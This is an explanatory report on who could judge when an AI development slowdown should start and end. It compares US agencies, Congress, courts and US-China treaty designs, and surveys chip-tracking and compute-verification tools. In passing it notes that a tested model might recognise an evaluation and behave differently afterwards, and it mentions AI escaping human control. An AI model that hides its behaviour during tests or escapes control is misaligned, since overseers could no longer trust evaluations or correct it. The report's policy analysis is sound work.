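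The US government's powers are weaker. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amodei welcomed it but warned, according to InfoCom, that one company breaking such promises would be enough to put the public at risk.

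The AI Futures Project claims that the US government could require companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. A commenter on its blog objected that no law allows this. The Fable order partly supports both claims. The government stopped public access to two models within a day, but it had to stretch export law, which governs who gets a technology rather than how fast a company develops it.

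Congress has not passed any of the bills relevant to this question, including the ban on superintelligence proposed by Sanders and Casar. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying an advanced system, but as introduced it did not require them to pass. Amodei and Mowshowitz both support three bills to tighten controls on chips and related technology. These would make a slowdown easier by protecting the American lead, but they would not slow any American company themselves.

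Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats then take control of both chambers. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) predicts that they will be more willing to regulate AI but that the White House will respond coolly. If Trump vetoed a slowdown law, its supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. Once the law was in force, a later president who wanted to keep the slowdown could likewise veto its repeal, and 34 of the 100 senators would be enough to sustain that veto.

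### How the FAA returned the 737 MAX to service

Amodei's comparison with aviation is useful because the FAA has ended a closely watched halt. The agency grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people, and let it fly again in November 2020.

The FAA's record on the start condition was poor. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. Even then, China, the EU and many other countries grounded the MAX before the United States did. The FAA had estimated the risk, but nothing required it to act once the estimate reached a certain level.

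The FAA handled the end condition better. It set the criterion itself, as a list of required changes. The software had to compare two sensors and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly, Boeing had to correct some wiring, and pilots had to train in a simulator. The agency published the proposed requirements in August 2020 and took public comments. Its own engineers and pilots tested the changes, and a board that included specialists from NASA and the Air Force reviewed the work. The FAA's head, Steve Dickson, a former airline pilot, flew the aircraft before he signed the order that ended the grounding.

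So the same agency wrote the criterion and judged that it had been met. It also withstood considerable pressure. Boeing had hoped to return the aircraft to service around the end of 2019, but Dickson told the company that December that its timetable was unrealistic. Boeing stopped production the next month.

The FAA had been less independent before the crashes. It had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for it, partly because they knew the aircraft better than FAA staff did. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software. Lack of expertise and capture were a single problem here, because an agency that can't do the work itself has to rely on people the company pays. During the grounding, the FAA took back responsibility for approving each new MAX for flight.

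An AI agency would be tempted to delegate for the same reason, and companies have already shown they can treat official paperwork as a formality. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and uses another to make decisions. The agency would need enough staff to examine the models, not just the documents. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that a government can hire people who can do this.

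Other regulators also checked the FAA's work. The European regulator did its own review and cleared the MAX two months after the FAA did, with some additional requirements. Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights on the MAX until January 2023. Boeing sells aircraft worldwide, so it couldn't rely on a lenient decision at home. AI developers care about foreign markets too, but they don't need foreign approval to train a model.

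The MAX was also an easier case than a frontier model because investigators knew why it had crashed. The agency could test the repair on the same aircraft that would return to service and measure the result against decades-old safety rules. Even so, the agency's list covered only the faults that people had looked for. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because of a manufacturing error unrelated to the software.

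### How the gain-of-function pause ended

The US government has also halted a line of research because of what it might lead to. In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for some "gain-of-function" experiments that were likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or better at spreading through the air between mammals. The director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, later said the pause had stopped 21 projects, 10 of which received exceptions.

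A federal advisory board spent much of the pause studying the risks and benefits, helped by a commissioned analysis of more than a thousand pages. In 2016 it recommended extra review for the small share of experiments that could create a pandemic virus, but it didn't conclude that the research was safe. Following this recommendation, the White House announced in January 2017 that a funding agency could lift the pause once the agency had adopted a suitable review process. The health department adopted one in December 2017, and the NIH, which belongs to that department, lifted the pause the same day.

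The White House therefore set the criterion, and the department that funds the research judged that it had met the criterion by writing a review procedure. Reviewers would ask of each proposal whether its benefits justified its risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question, so nobody had to certify the whole field. An AI slowdown could end the same way, with separate decisions on each large training run replacing a general limit. That would suit a judge who can assess one well-described model but not whether AI in general has become safe.

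The process was weak because the reviewers saw only the proposals that the funding agency chose to refer, and it referred only a handful in the first five years. The health department kept the reviewers' names secret, and the journal *Science* revealed in 2019 that the department had approved two influenza projects without announcing it. In May 2025 Trump ordered a new pause on funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy. An AI agency could avoid part of this problem by reviewing every frontier training run instead of waiting for referrals, since so few companies train frontier models.

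The pause also worked only through federal funding, so privately funded laboratories could carry on. Frontier AI developers get their money from investors and customers, so a government would need a law to stop them.

### Capture, and who checks the regulator

Critics of Amodei's plan mostly distrust the judge it would create. HotAir argues that almost everyone qualified to evaluate frontier models comes from a movement with close financial and personal ties to Anthropic, so licensed evaluators would be the company's friends. The column exaggerates in saying that Anthropic or its circle controls all the evaluators. Still, the pool of experts is small, and many have worked for the companies or share donors with them. An agency should therefore publish its evaluators' interests and bar them from evaluating companies they have ties to or compete with.

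Critics also complain that Anthropic wants rules that will burden its competitors. One objection published in HotAir is that draft legislation circulated by the company would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about 1% of what today's frontier models use. That threshold alone would be far too low for a law about frontier models. But Anthropic's published framework applies only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research, which would exempt nearly all small companies. If the draft bill omits that condition, the critics are right to want it restored.

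Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI and not at all about aligning the officials who would control it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This criticism is unfair to the June proposals, which include a call for safeguards against arbitrary decisions and limit the blocking power to four kinds of risk. Le Pogam is right, though, that the regulator is a single point of failure. If it wrongly lifts a limit, every company speeds up at once, whereas one company's mistake about its own model may be contained.

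Secrecy makes the regulator harder to check. When METR estimated in November how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The regulator would often have to rely on confidential evidence like this. It could still publish its criterion, its conclusion and any dissent among its experts, and a congressional committee or a court could read the rest in private.

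### Agency, legislature or court

Congress and the courts could also do more than check an agency, since either could in principle make the finding itself.

| Judge | Speed | Knowledge | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Can act within a day, as Commerce did with Fable 5, or take 20 months, as the FAA did with the MAX | Can employ testers and demand records | Depends on how clearly the law limits its choices |
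| Legislature | Usually months or years | Depends on hearings and outside advice | Strong, because voters can remove its members |
| Court | Days for an emergency order, often years for a final ruling | Mostly what the two sides present | Strong on whether an action is lawful, weak on how much risk to accept |

Congress is too slow to judge individual models. It passed its main reform of aircraft certification in December 2020, a month after the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service. Congress is much better suited to choices that should last, such as how much risk to tolerate and whether a slowdown continues when the agency can't decide.

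Courts can act quickly when an order is plainly unlawful. Geo News reports that a judge threw out the Pentagon's directive against Anthropic. But courts are less suited to being the main judge of danger, because they must wait for somebody to sue, and companies are more likely to sue over a slowdown than others are to sue for one. Someone who fears a catastrophe may not have the right to sue, since US federal courts generally require a concrete and imminent injury. After harm occurs, courts can decide who was at fault. Amodei wants companies to remain liable even if they have complied with every safety rule, but damages could not make up for an irreversible loss of control.

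How Congress words the criterion determines how much the courts will decide. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. They still tend to defer on technical findings. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Court told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. If Congress lets an agency block models that pose "unacceptable risk" without defining the term, a company can argue in court about what "unacceptable" means, and a judge with no training in AI may decide. If Congress instead sets a maximum probability of catastrophe and tells the agency to estimate it for each model, most disputes will be about the estimate, and the agency will usually win those.

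## International bodies as judge

An American agency could order American developers to slow down, but its finding would not bind a developer in China. A slowdown that covers both countries needs a finding that both governments accept. One government could make that finding, the two could make it together, or they could leave it to a body they set up.

### Why a state may reject the finding

Governments have refused to accept findings from rivals and from international bodies. In February 2003 the United States presented the UN Security Council with intelligence that Iraq was hiding banned weapons, but failed to persuade France, Russia or China to support an invasion. In March the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, reported that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded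 within two weeks, and the inspectors turned out to be right. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected China's historic claims to much of the South China Sea, and China declared the ruling null and void.

With AI, the timing alone could make a rival's finding suspicious. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. A slowdown that froze both sides would preserve the American lead, so Chinese officials would have reason to doubt an American finding that models had just become too dangerous. If China was catching up during the slowdown, American officials would have reason to doubt a Chinese finding that the slowdown must continue. Publishing the evidence might not settle the argument, because detailed proof that a model can break into critical systems also helps attackers.

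A neutral body has no lead in AI to protect, but Finke expects governments to see a council they can't overrule as a loss of sovereignty, which would make some of them unwilling to sign. He also assumes that countries can't switch off one another's AI hardware. A government that broke the agreement would then mainly harm its own reputation, and it might accept that if it expected to gain a decisive lead.

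### A council of two great powers

In Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, the United States and China judge together, as the first members of an Executive Council that makes the political decisions. A separate technical body proposes changes to the rules, keeps a list of permitted AI methods and coordinates inspections. The Council appoints the technical body's director-general for four years, renewable once, and can recall them at any time. Either Council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

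The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thousandth of what today's frontier models use. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either can refuse. If monitoring then reveals worrying abilities, the technical body can order a pause until it considers the run safe. Technical staff therefore judge when the conditions for starting and ending a pause on a single run have been met. But the United States could apparently use its veto to cancel a pause the technical body ordered for an American run.

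A country that suspects another of cheating first notifies it. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the accuser, the Council takes over. It can ask the technical body for more documents. If it finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, or call for sanctions.

This procedure could work against a small country, but hardly against either Council member, because the Council acts by consensus. If China suspected a secret data centre in Nevada, the United States would have to vote for an inspection of its own territory and approve the inspectors. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser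 nor the accused may vote. If one member of a two-member council accused the other, that rule would leave nobody to vote. Even a rule that favours inspections may not be enough, since no country requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

In practice each great power would judge the other. The technical body must give both everything it learns, and each also does its own verification. A member with credible evidence of forbidden development may respond with measures ranging from cyberattacks to military strikes, normally after trying sanctions and diplomacy. The Council reviews the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues wrote this threat into the agreement because they think a clear threat deters better than an implied one. They may be right, but the agreement could cause the kind of catastrophe it is meant to prevent if one nuclear power acted on a mistaken finding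 about the other.

The Council can also amend the agreement for everybody. Other countries may suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement can adapt faster when few countries have to approve a change. A country that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

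### Plan A's pause and restart

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* gives the same two countries, the United States and China, the central role in a scenario called Plan A, which it presents as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted. According to Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

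In Gan's summary, the two governments decide on both the pause and the restart. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, but this only shows whether each side is keeping to the pause. The governments still have to agree on when AI has reached the level of top human experts. Suppose the best American model outperforms those experts in 19 of 20 fields and the best Chinese model does so in 15. The United States could say that the level has been reached and both should stop, while China could insist on all 20 fields and use the delay to catch up. They would have less room to disagree if both had accepted a test in 2029, before either knew who would be ahead.

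The restart is harder to judge. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the purpose of the delay is to have the world ready when superintelligence comes, and no test measures readiness. The two governments' position has also changed since 2035. Starting the pause takes both of them, but either can end it by resuming development, since the other would probably follow.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* acknowledges this danger when it explains why the plan rejects a complete and permanent pause. It predicts that such a pause would fall apart within years or decades, perhaps restarting the race in a worse political climate, and that a longer pause would give secret projects more time to succeed. The same pressures would build up over five years. In 2040 the two governments would have to ask whether restarting together, even somewhat too early, was safer than waiting for one of them to restart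 alone.

### Finke's five-year agreement

Finke recommends a five-year agreement that limits training compute from the first day. During those five years, its members would set up an organisation to propose conditions for raising the limit and later judge whether they have been met. The conditions must cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The members would then decide whether to accept the proposed conditions. If they can't agree by the end of the fifth year, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

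The organisation would judge whether the conditions have been met, but only after governments had approved those conditions. Finke wants governments' approval because some will fear AI more than others, and an organisation acting alone might choose conditions that are too lax or too strict. If unanimous approval seems unlikely, he would let a chosen group of members approve the conditions for everyone.

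A member could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke sets the period at four months so that members could leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement, until then far behind, got enough chips for the largest permitted training run and began building a data centre for them. Finke assumes that the compute limit roughly matches what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. The fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months, but the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four. A member that gave notice when construction began could therefore leave by the time the data centre opened, even if construction took only four months. In Koremenos and Nau's study of 86 international agreements, a four-month notice period falls at the 28th percentile, so it is fairly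 short.

The calculation allows no time for the members to discover the construction site. If they noticed it six weeks late, the outsider could train for six weeks before they were free to respond. Finke acknowledges that construction may get faster and that reliable tracking of chips would change the calculation. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

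### A disagreement in year five

Suppose the organisation proposes in the fifth year to raise the compute limit only after researchers have shown in independent tests that they can detect hidden aims in a model, and the United States considers this too strict. It can reject the conditions and refuse the two-year extension. The agreement and its compute limit would then end, even if the organisation and every other member wanted both to continue.

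China might instead consider the same conditions too lax. It could reject them and ask for the extension, but if the United States refused, China would have to choose between lax conditions and no limit at all, and would probably accept the lax conditions. In both cases, the great power that would mind the end of the agreement least has the advantage. The organisation would know this from the start and would be tempted to propose whatever that power was likely to accept.

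The extension only moves the deadline to year seven, and Finke gives no rule for a disagreement then. The members could reverse the default, so that the limit stayed in force until they accepted the conditions. But an impatient power could then withdraw by giving four months' notice and citing some extraordinary event. Letting a smaller group approve the conditions has the same weakness if the group excludes the power that objects.

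The design would still make it harder for a government to refuse. By year five the organisation would have evidence of how safety research was progressing under the limit, and a government that rejected its conditions would be rejecting a written proposal that others supported. This matters if, as Finke assumes, reputation is the main thing that holds the members to the agreement.

### Who judges a withdrawal

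The treaties Finke surveyed include no example of a judge finding that a treaty has achieved its purpose, but several let a country decide for itself that it has to leave. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against long-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union could each withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States withdrew in 2002. President George W. Bush said that the treaty kept the government from developing protection against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles, and that the world had changed since the Soviet collapse. Russia called the decision a mistake but accepted that the treaty allowed it.

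North Korea used a similar clause in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. It announced its withdrawal in 1993, reversed this before the notice period ended, and withdrew in 2003, citing American hostility and an IAEA resolution. Many members do not recognise this withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. In February 2003 the IAEA's board found, by 31 votes to none with two abstentions, that North Korea had broken its inspection obligations, and it referred the matter to the Security Council. The Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

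Other countries accepted one withdrawal and disputed the other, but both of the withdrawing countries left. An AI agreement with the same clause would let a member leave over a suspected secret project that nobody else had confirmed. The members could at least require a departing member to give its evidence to the organisation, which would publish an opinion before the notice period ended. The opinion couldn't stop the withdrawal, but it would help the others decide whether to leave too, stay in or impose sanctions.

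### How the Montreal Protocol uses experts

The members of the Montreal Protocol, who have phased out most chemicals that damage the ozone layer, have had more success with expert findings. At least every four years, they reassess the controls using reports from three panels, which cover the science of the ozone layer, the effects of its depletion, and technology and economics. In 1987 the members agreed to halve the main ozone-depleting chemicals by the end of the century. After the panels' first reports in 1989, they decided to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrial countries.

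The panels advise the governments, which make the decisions. If governments cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the controls on a listed chemical for every member, including those that voted against the change. That majority must include most of the developing countries that vote and most of the other countries that vote, so neither group can outvote the other. In practice, members have relied on consensus.

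The Montreal Protocol's exemptions are the closest parallel to relaxing a slowdown. Industrial countries had to give up methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, but a government could ask for an exemption for crops on which nothing else worked well. An expert committee examined each request and recommended an amount, and then the members decided. In 2003 they could not agree, largely because of the size of the American request, so they held a special meeting the following March. The experts had narrowed the dispute to particular crops and quantities, but governments still had to bargain over the final amounts.

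An AI panel would have a harder job than the ozone panels. Any country with the right instruments could measure the ozone layer, but much of the evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies that build them. Ozone depletion was also slow. If the length of task that AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow 4,096-fold between two assessments four years apart, so an AI panel would have to report every few months. Like the ozone panels, it could still draw experts from many countries and from industry, so that no government could easily dismiss a report as a rival's work.

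### Four ways to decide

The table applies four decision rules to Finke's scenario, in which 33 countries (China and the 32 NATO members) have to decide whether to raise a compute limit that otherwise stays in force.

| Decision rule | What it takes to raise the limit | If one great power objects | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | All 33 members agree | The limit stays | One small country can hold out |
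| Three-quarters majority | 25 members agree | The limit can still rise | The outvoted power leaves |
| Joint decision by the leading powers | The United States and China agree | The limit stays | Both want to resume too early |
| Binding expert body | The experts find the condition met | The limit rises | The power disables or ignores the body |

Unanimity protects every country's sovereignty but makes a slowdown very hard to end. If each of the 33 members were 95% likely to accept a sound proposal and decided independently, all of them would accept it only about 18% of the time. Allies tend to vote together, so the real chance would be higher, but any member could still demand favours in exchange for its vote.

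A three-quarters majority solves that problem but creates a worse one, because the NATO countries could outvote China on everything, so China would be unlikely to sign. One fix, based on the Montreal Protocol's double majority, is to require a broad majority that includes both the United States and China, which would give each of them a veto.

A joint decision by the two powers is much faster. If each again has a 95% chance of accepting a sound proposal, both would accept it about 90% of the time. But their vetoes protect the world only while at least one of them is cautious. If American and Chinese leaders came to care more about growth than risk, they could lift the limit together, and the other 31 members would share the danger without having had a vote on the decision.

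A binding expert body would be the least likely to trade safety for growth, but it would need the great powers to keep it working. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body came close to being one. Its rulings on trade disputes took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject them. The United States objected to how it used this power and blocked the appointment of new judges, which left the body with too few judges to hear appeals in December 2019.

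These rules can be combined. For example, the members could raise the limit only if the experts found the condition met and both great powers then agreed. The experts' role would be easier for the powers to accept because the experts could not force a higher limit on either of them, but they could still stop the two from raising it too early. Requiring more approvals also makes it more likely that a sound proposal will be blocked. If the experts and each power were independently 80% likely to approve such a proposal, all three would approve it only about half the time.

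### Official talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but not yet about who would judge whether the conditions for starting and ending a slowdown have been met. In September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese government calls it the "AI Dialogue".

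Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before Trump's November visit to Shenzhen that the two sides would advance the dialogue there. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he wanted them to use it to prevent misunderstandings, keep human judgment in control and share good practices for testing advanced models. Shared testing methods would help a future slowdown most, because two governments that measure models the same way are more likely to agree that a model has crossed a threshold. The incident channel could also supply evidence, though each government would presumably decide what to report.

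Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump said the same day that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Trump's position seems to rule out a binding international body for now, but the two powers could still make decisions together.

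The clearest result was about weapons. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it does not limit how capable AI may become. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* noted that both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China had objected.

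As of early December, it is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place as a separate meeting. Scher and colleagues also expect an agreement to begin with transparency and confidence-building, so modest talks are compatible with a later deal. But that deal may be a long way off. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty nine years after they opened their hotline in 1963. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before their trade truce runs out on 10 January.

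## Monitoring technologies needed to carry out and enforce a slowdown

If the United States and China agreed to slow AI development, each would want proof that the other was keeping to the limit. Whoever decided when to end the slowdown would want evidence that more capable models would be safe to build. A camera in a data centre can help show that nobody is training a new model there, but it can't show whether researchers have learned to detect a model's hidden aims.

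Nearly all the tools researchers have proposed check compliance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to enforce a ban on certain AI research, only one of which is mainly a test of what models can do. Even that test is meant to catch cheating, since an unexplained improvement in a model suggests that somebody broke the rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a broader survey, has three goals: finding chips, showing that nobody is using them for a large training run, and making sure that a test of a rival's model is genuine. The third would also help whoever judges whether the conditions for starting or ending a slowdown have been met.

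Such a test is awkward because the owner won't hand over the model and the tester won't reveal the questions. Some Nvidia chips can run a program in a sealed environment that both sides have approved and neither can see inside. Software can also compute a fingerprint of the model, a short number that changes if anybody alters the weights, so the tester can confirm that the owner later uses the model it submitted. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions soon but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-funded government. The method would prove which model took the test, but a model that recognised the test could still behave differently afterwards.

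Some monitoring tools could help both to enforce a slowdown and to judge whether its conditions have been met. Records of how a company uses AI in its research would show whether it is respecting a limit on that use. They would also show how much AI is speeding up the research, which could be a condition for starting a slowdown. But a long run of clean inspections would not show that the limit is no longer needed, because it shows only that members have kept to it.

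### Finding the chips

The table compares the main tools for monitoring and limiting the chips used in frontier training.

| Tool | Whose cooperation it needs | Readiness in late 2026 | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory with inspections | Chip owners and their governments | Usable now | Undeclared chips |
| Location checks by the chip itself | Chip makers, and owners of older chips | Needs better protection against tampering | What the chip is computing |
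| Satellites and other intelligence | Nobody's | In use for other purposes | Small sites, and what a large site is computing |
| Records of chip use | Owners, and a computing centre that both sides trust | Records are easy, reliable checks are not | Work on undeclared chips |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Owners | Probably needs only minor changes to existing equipment | Research that needs few chips |
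| Licences checked inside the chip | Chip makers and a licensing authority | Research designs | Chips made without the feature |
| Chips that can only run models | The chip supply chain, the United States and China | Some specialised chips exist, the wider system does not | Training on older chips |

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Advanced chips are easier to track because only a few companies make them, while secret data centres are hard to find and several small ones may be able to train a model together. Owners would declare their chips, and inspectors would count them and install cameras to make sure no one removed them. Inspections could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in.

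The count is useful only if inspectors can compare it with the number of chips made. Suppose manufacturers' records show a million chips delivered to a country. Inspectors find 960,000, and the owners have records of scrapping another 15,000, so 25,000 are missing. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus, a science magazine, that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. With 25,000 similar chips, the same run would take 16 to 24 months. A judge would have to decide whether to treat the missing chips as a breach, as bad bookkeeping or as a reason for another inspection.

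A chip could also report its location. Servers around the world would send the chip a message, and it would send back a reply signed with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 6 milliseconds is at most about 600 kilometres from the server. This reveals only the chip's region, which owners may find easier to accept than a site visit. The method fails if somebody extracts the key, because another device could then reply in the chip's place. Existing chips would need a second processor to do this.

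Satellites can monitor a country without its permission. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START let each side watch the other with its own intelligence systems and forbade interference with those systems. A large data centre is hard to hide because of its size and the electricity it needs. If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, 100,000 chips draw 150 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. But some important research needs only eight chips, which draw about as much power as a home charger for an electric car.

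### Checking what the chips are doing

After locating the chips, inspectors would have to find out what the owners use them for. One approach, compute accounting, resembles a financial audit. The owner records every job, and inspectors check the records to verify that too little computing time is left over for a forbidden training run.

A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm how 96% of them were used, 288,000 are left unexplained. The owner can't have completed a forbidden run that needs a million chip-hours in that month. But after four months at this rate, the unexplained hours reach 1.15 million, which is enough for the run. Inspectors therefore have to add up the gaps over time, and across any data centres that could be used together.

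Inspectors could check a record by repeating some of the declared jobs and comparing the results. The owner would have to trust that the computers used for this wouldn't leak its code, and the inspectors would have to trust that they wouldn't give false results. Scher and Thiergart say this would be difficult to achieve. Inspectors could instead measure something less revealing, such as how much power the chips draw, but such measurements are unreliable when a government is trying to disguise the work.

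*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* describes three ways inspectors could confirm that chips are running only finished models, at least one of which would have to work very well. Inspectors would need to account for more than 95% of the computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes so that a training run would lose its progress, or recompute the chips' outputs so thoroughly that almost no hidden data could leave with them. The paper's author knew of no working demonstration that met any of these standards.

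Explaining 95% of the work done on monitored chips may not be enough for a large country. If it has a million of these chips, the unexplained 5% equals the work of 50,000 chips, which could repeat Astra's training in 8 to 12 months. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third each year, then two years later the same gap would be enough to train an equally capable model in about a month.

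Slower connections between groups of chips could make training impractical without anyone reading the owner's code. As Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains, every chip in a training run has to share its results with the others before the next step can begin. Running a finished model sends out much less data, mostly the text of the answers. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. Customers would still get answers, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need to visit and watch the equipment. This looks closest to being ready of the methods for controlling chip use, although new ways to train with less communication would weaken it.

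### Limits inside the hardware

A limit built into the hardware could take effect without an inspector. In one design, a secure processor sits beside the AI chip and can record what is in the AI chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. The enclosure destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. That time has passed, but in June 2026 Scher still said that methods of verifying chip use need significant research.

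*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that works only while it has a valid licence. The chip produces a random number, an authority signs a licence for that number, and the chip checks the signature with a key built permanently into its circuits. An old licence can't be reused because each new licence needs a new random number. The paper's sample calculation assumes two licences a day for each of about a thousand blocks on a chip. At that rate, an authority could shut down a data centre within about half a day by no longer signing licences.

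Other researchers want to slow a chip down rather than turn it off. This work is also at an early stage. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a July 2026 paper, cites an undergraduate thesis from the same year.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats the capacities to restrict pretraining, later training and the running of models as separate. The authorities would need to be able to restrict the running of any dangerous model that already exists.

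### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian, proposed a "hardwired" pause of about ten years. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making chips that can only run existing ones. Training requires operations that running a finished model does not, such as working backwards from an error to adjust each weight. The new chips would perform these operations too poorly to train a frontier model. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Fithian, Barry Eichengreen and Wesley Holliday describe a stricter version, in which the manufacturer builds the weights of one approved model into the chip. Such chips exist, but few customers want them because new models keep replacing old ones, which a pause would prevent.

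Governments could enforce the change because few companies can make advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies the most advanced machines for printing them, and it depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. The plan therefore needs a handful of governments and suppliers to cooperate, above all the United States and China. Holliday told Nautilus that he and his colleagues studied only the case in which both countries want to pause if each can check the other. Fithian thinks a superpower outside the agreement could be slowed considerably but not easily stopped.

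The plan would still face the difficulties of monitoring existing chips. Companies already own large numbers of chips that can train models, and replacing them would take years. Until then, inspectors would need a nearly complete census and some way of showing that nobody was training on the old chips. Fithian admits that the tools for this are "still being developed", but he expects the scale of frontier training to give inspectors an advantage, because a cheat would have to divert a huge number of chips for months while pretending to use them for something else. He adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. His argument is convincing for the first years but weakens as training methods improve. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept that better methods would make cheating easier to hide and could limit how long the pause lasts.

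The new chips would not stop research either. An approved model could still think of better training methods and write the code for them, even though nobody could use the chips to train its successor. Ten years of such ideas could produce a sudden jump in AI capabilities when training resumed. The authorities could approve only models that are poor at AI research, but nobody can reliably show that a model is poor at it.

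A hardwired pause would be unusually hard to end early. If a judge found after four years that developers could safely continue, factories would first have to start making training chips again. The delay would protect against a rash decision to resume, but it would also postpone any benefits of a correct one. A hardwired pause would also limit the rapid catch-up after a pause that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes, because most of the compute companies had added would be useless for training.

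Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday would allow "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could use training chips for declared, open work. These sites could matter a great deal to the judge because, without them, a ten-year pause would produce little evidence about models stronger than those that existed when it began.

### Research that leaves little trace

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also restricts research, which is much harder to monitor than training. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of those methods with less computing capacity than eight H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Eight H100s are more than most people own, but he knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

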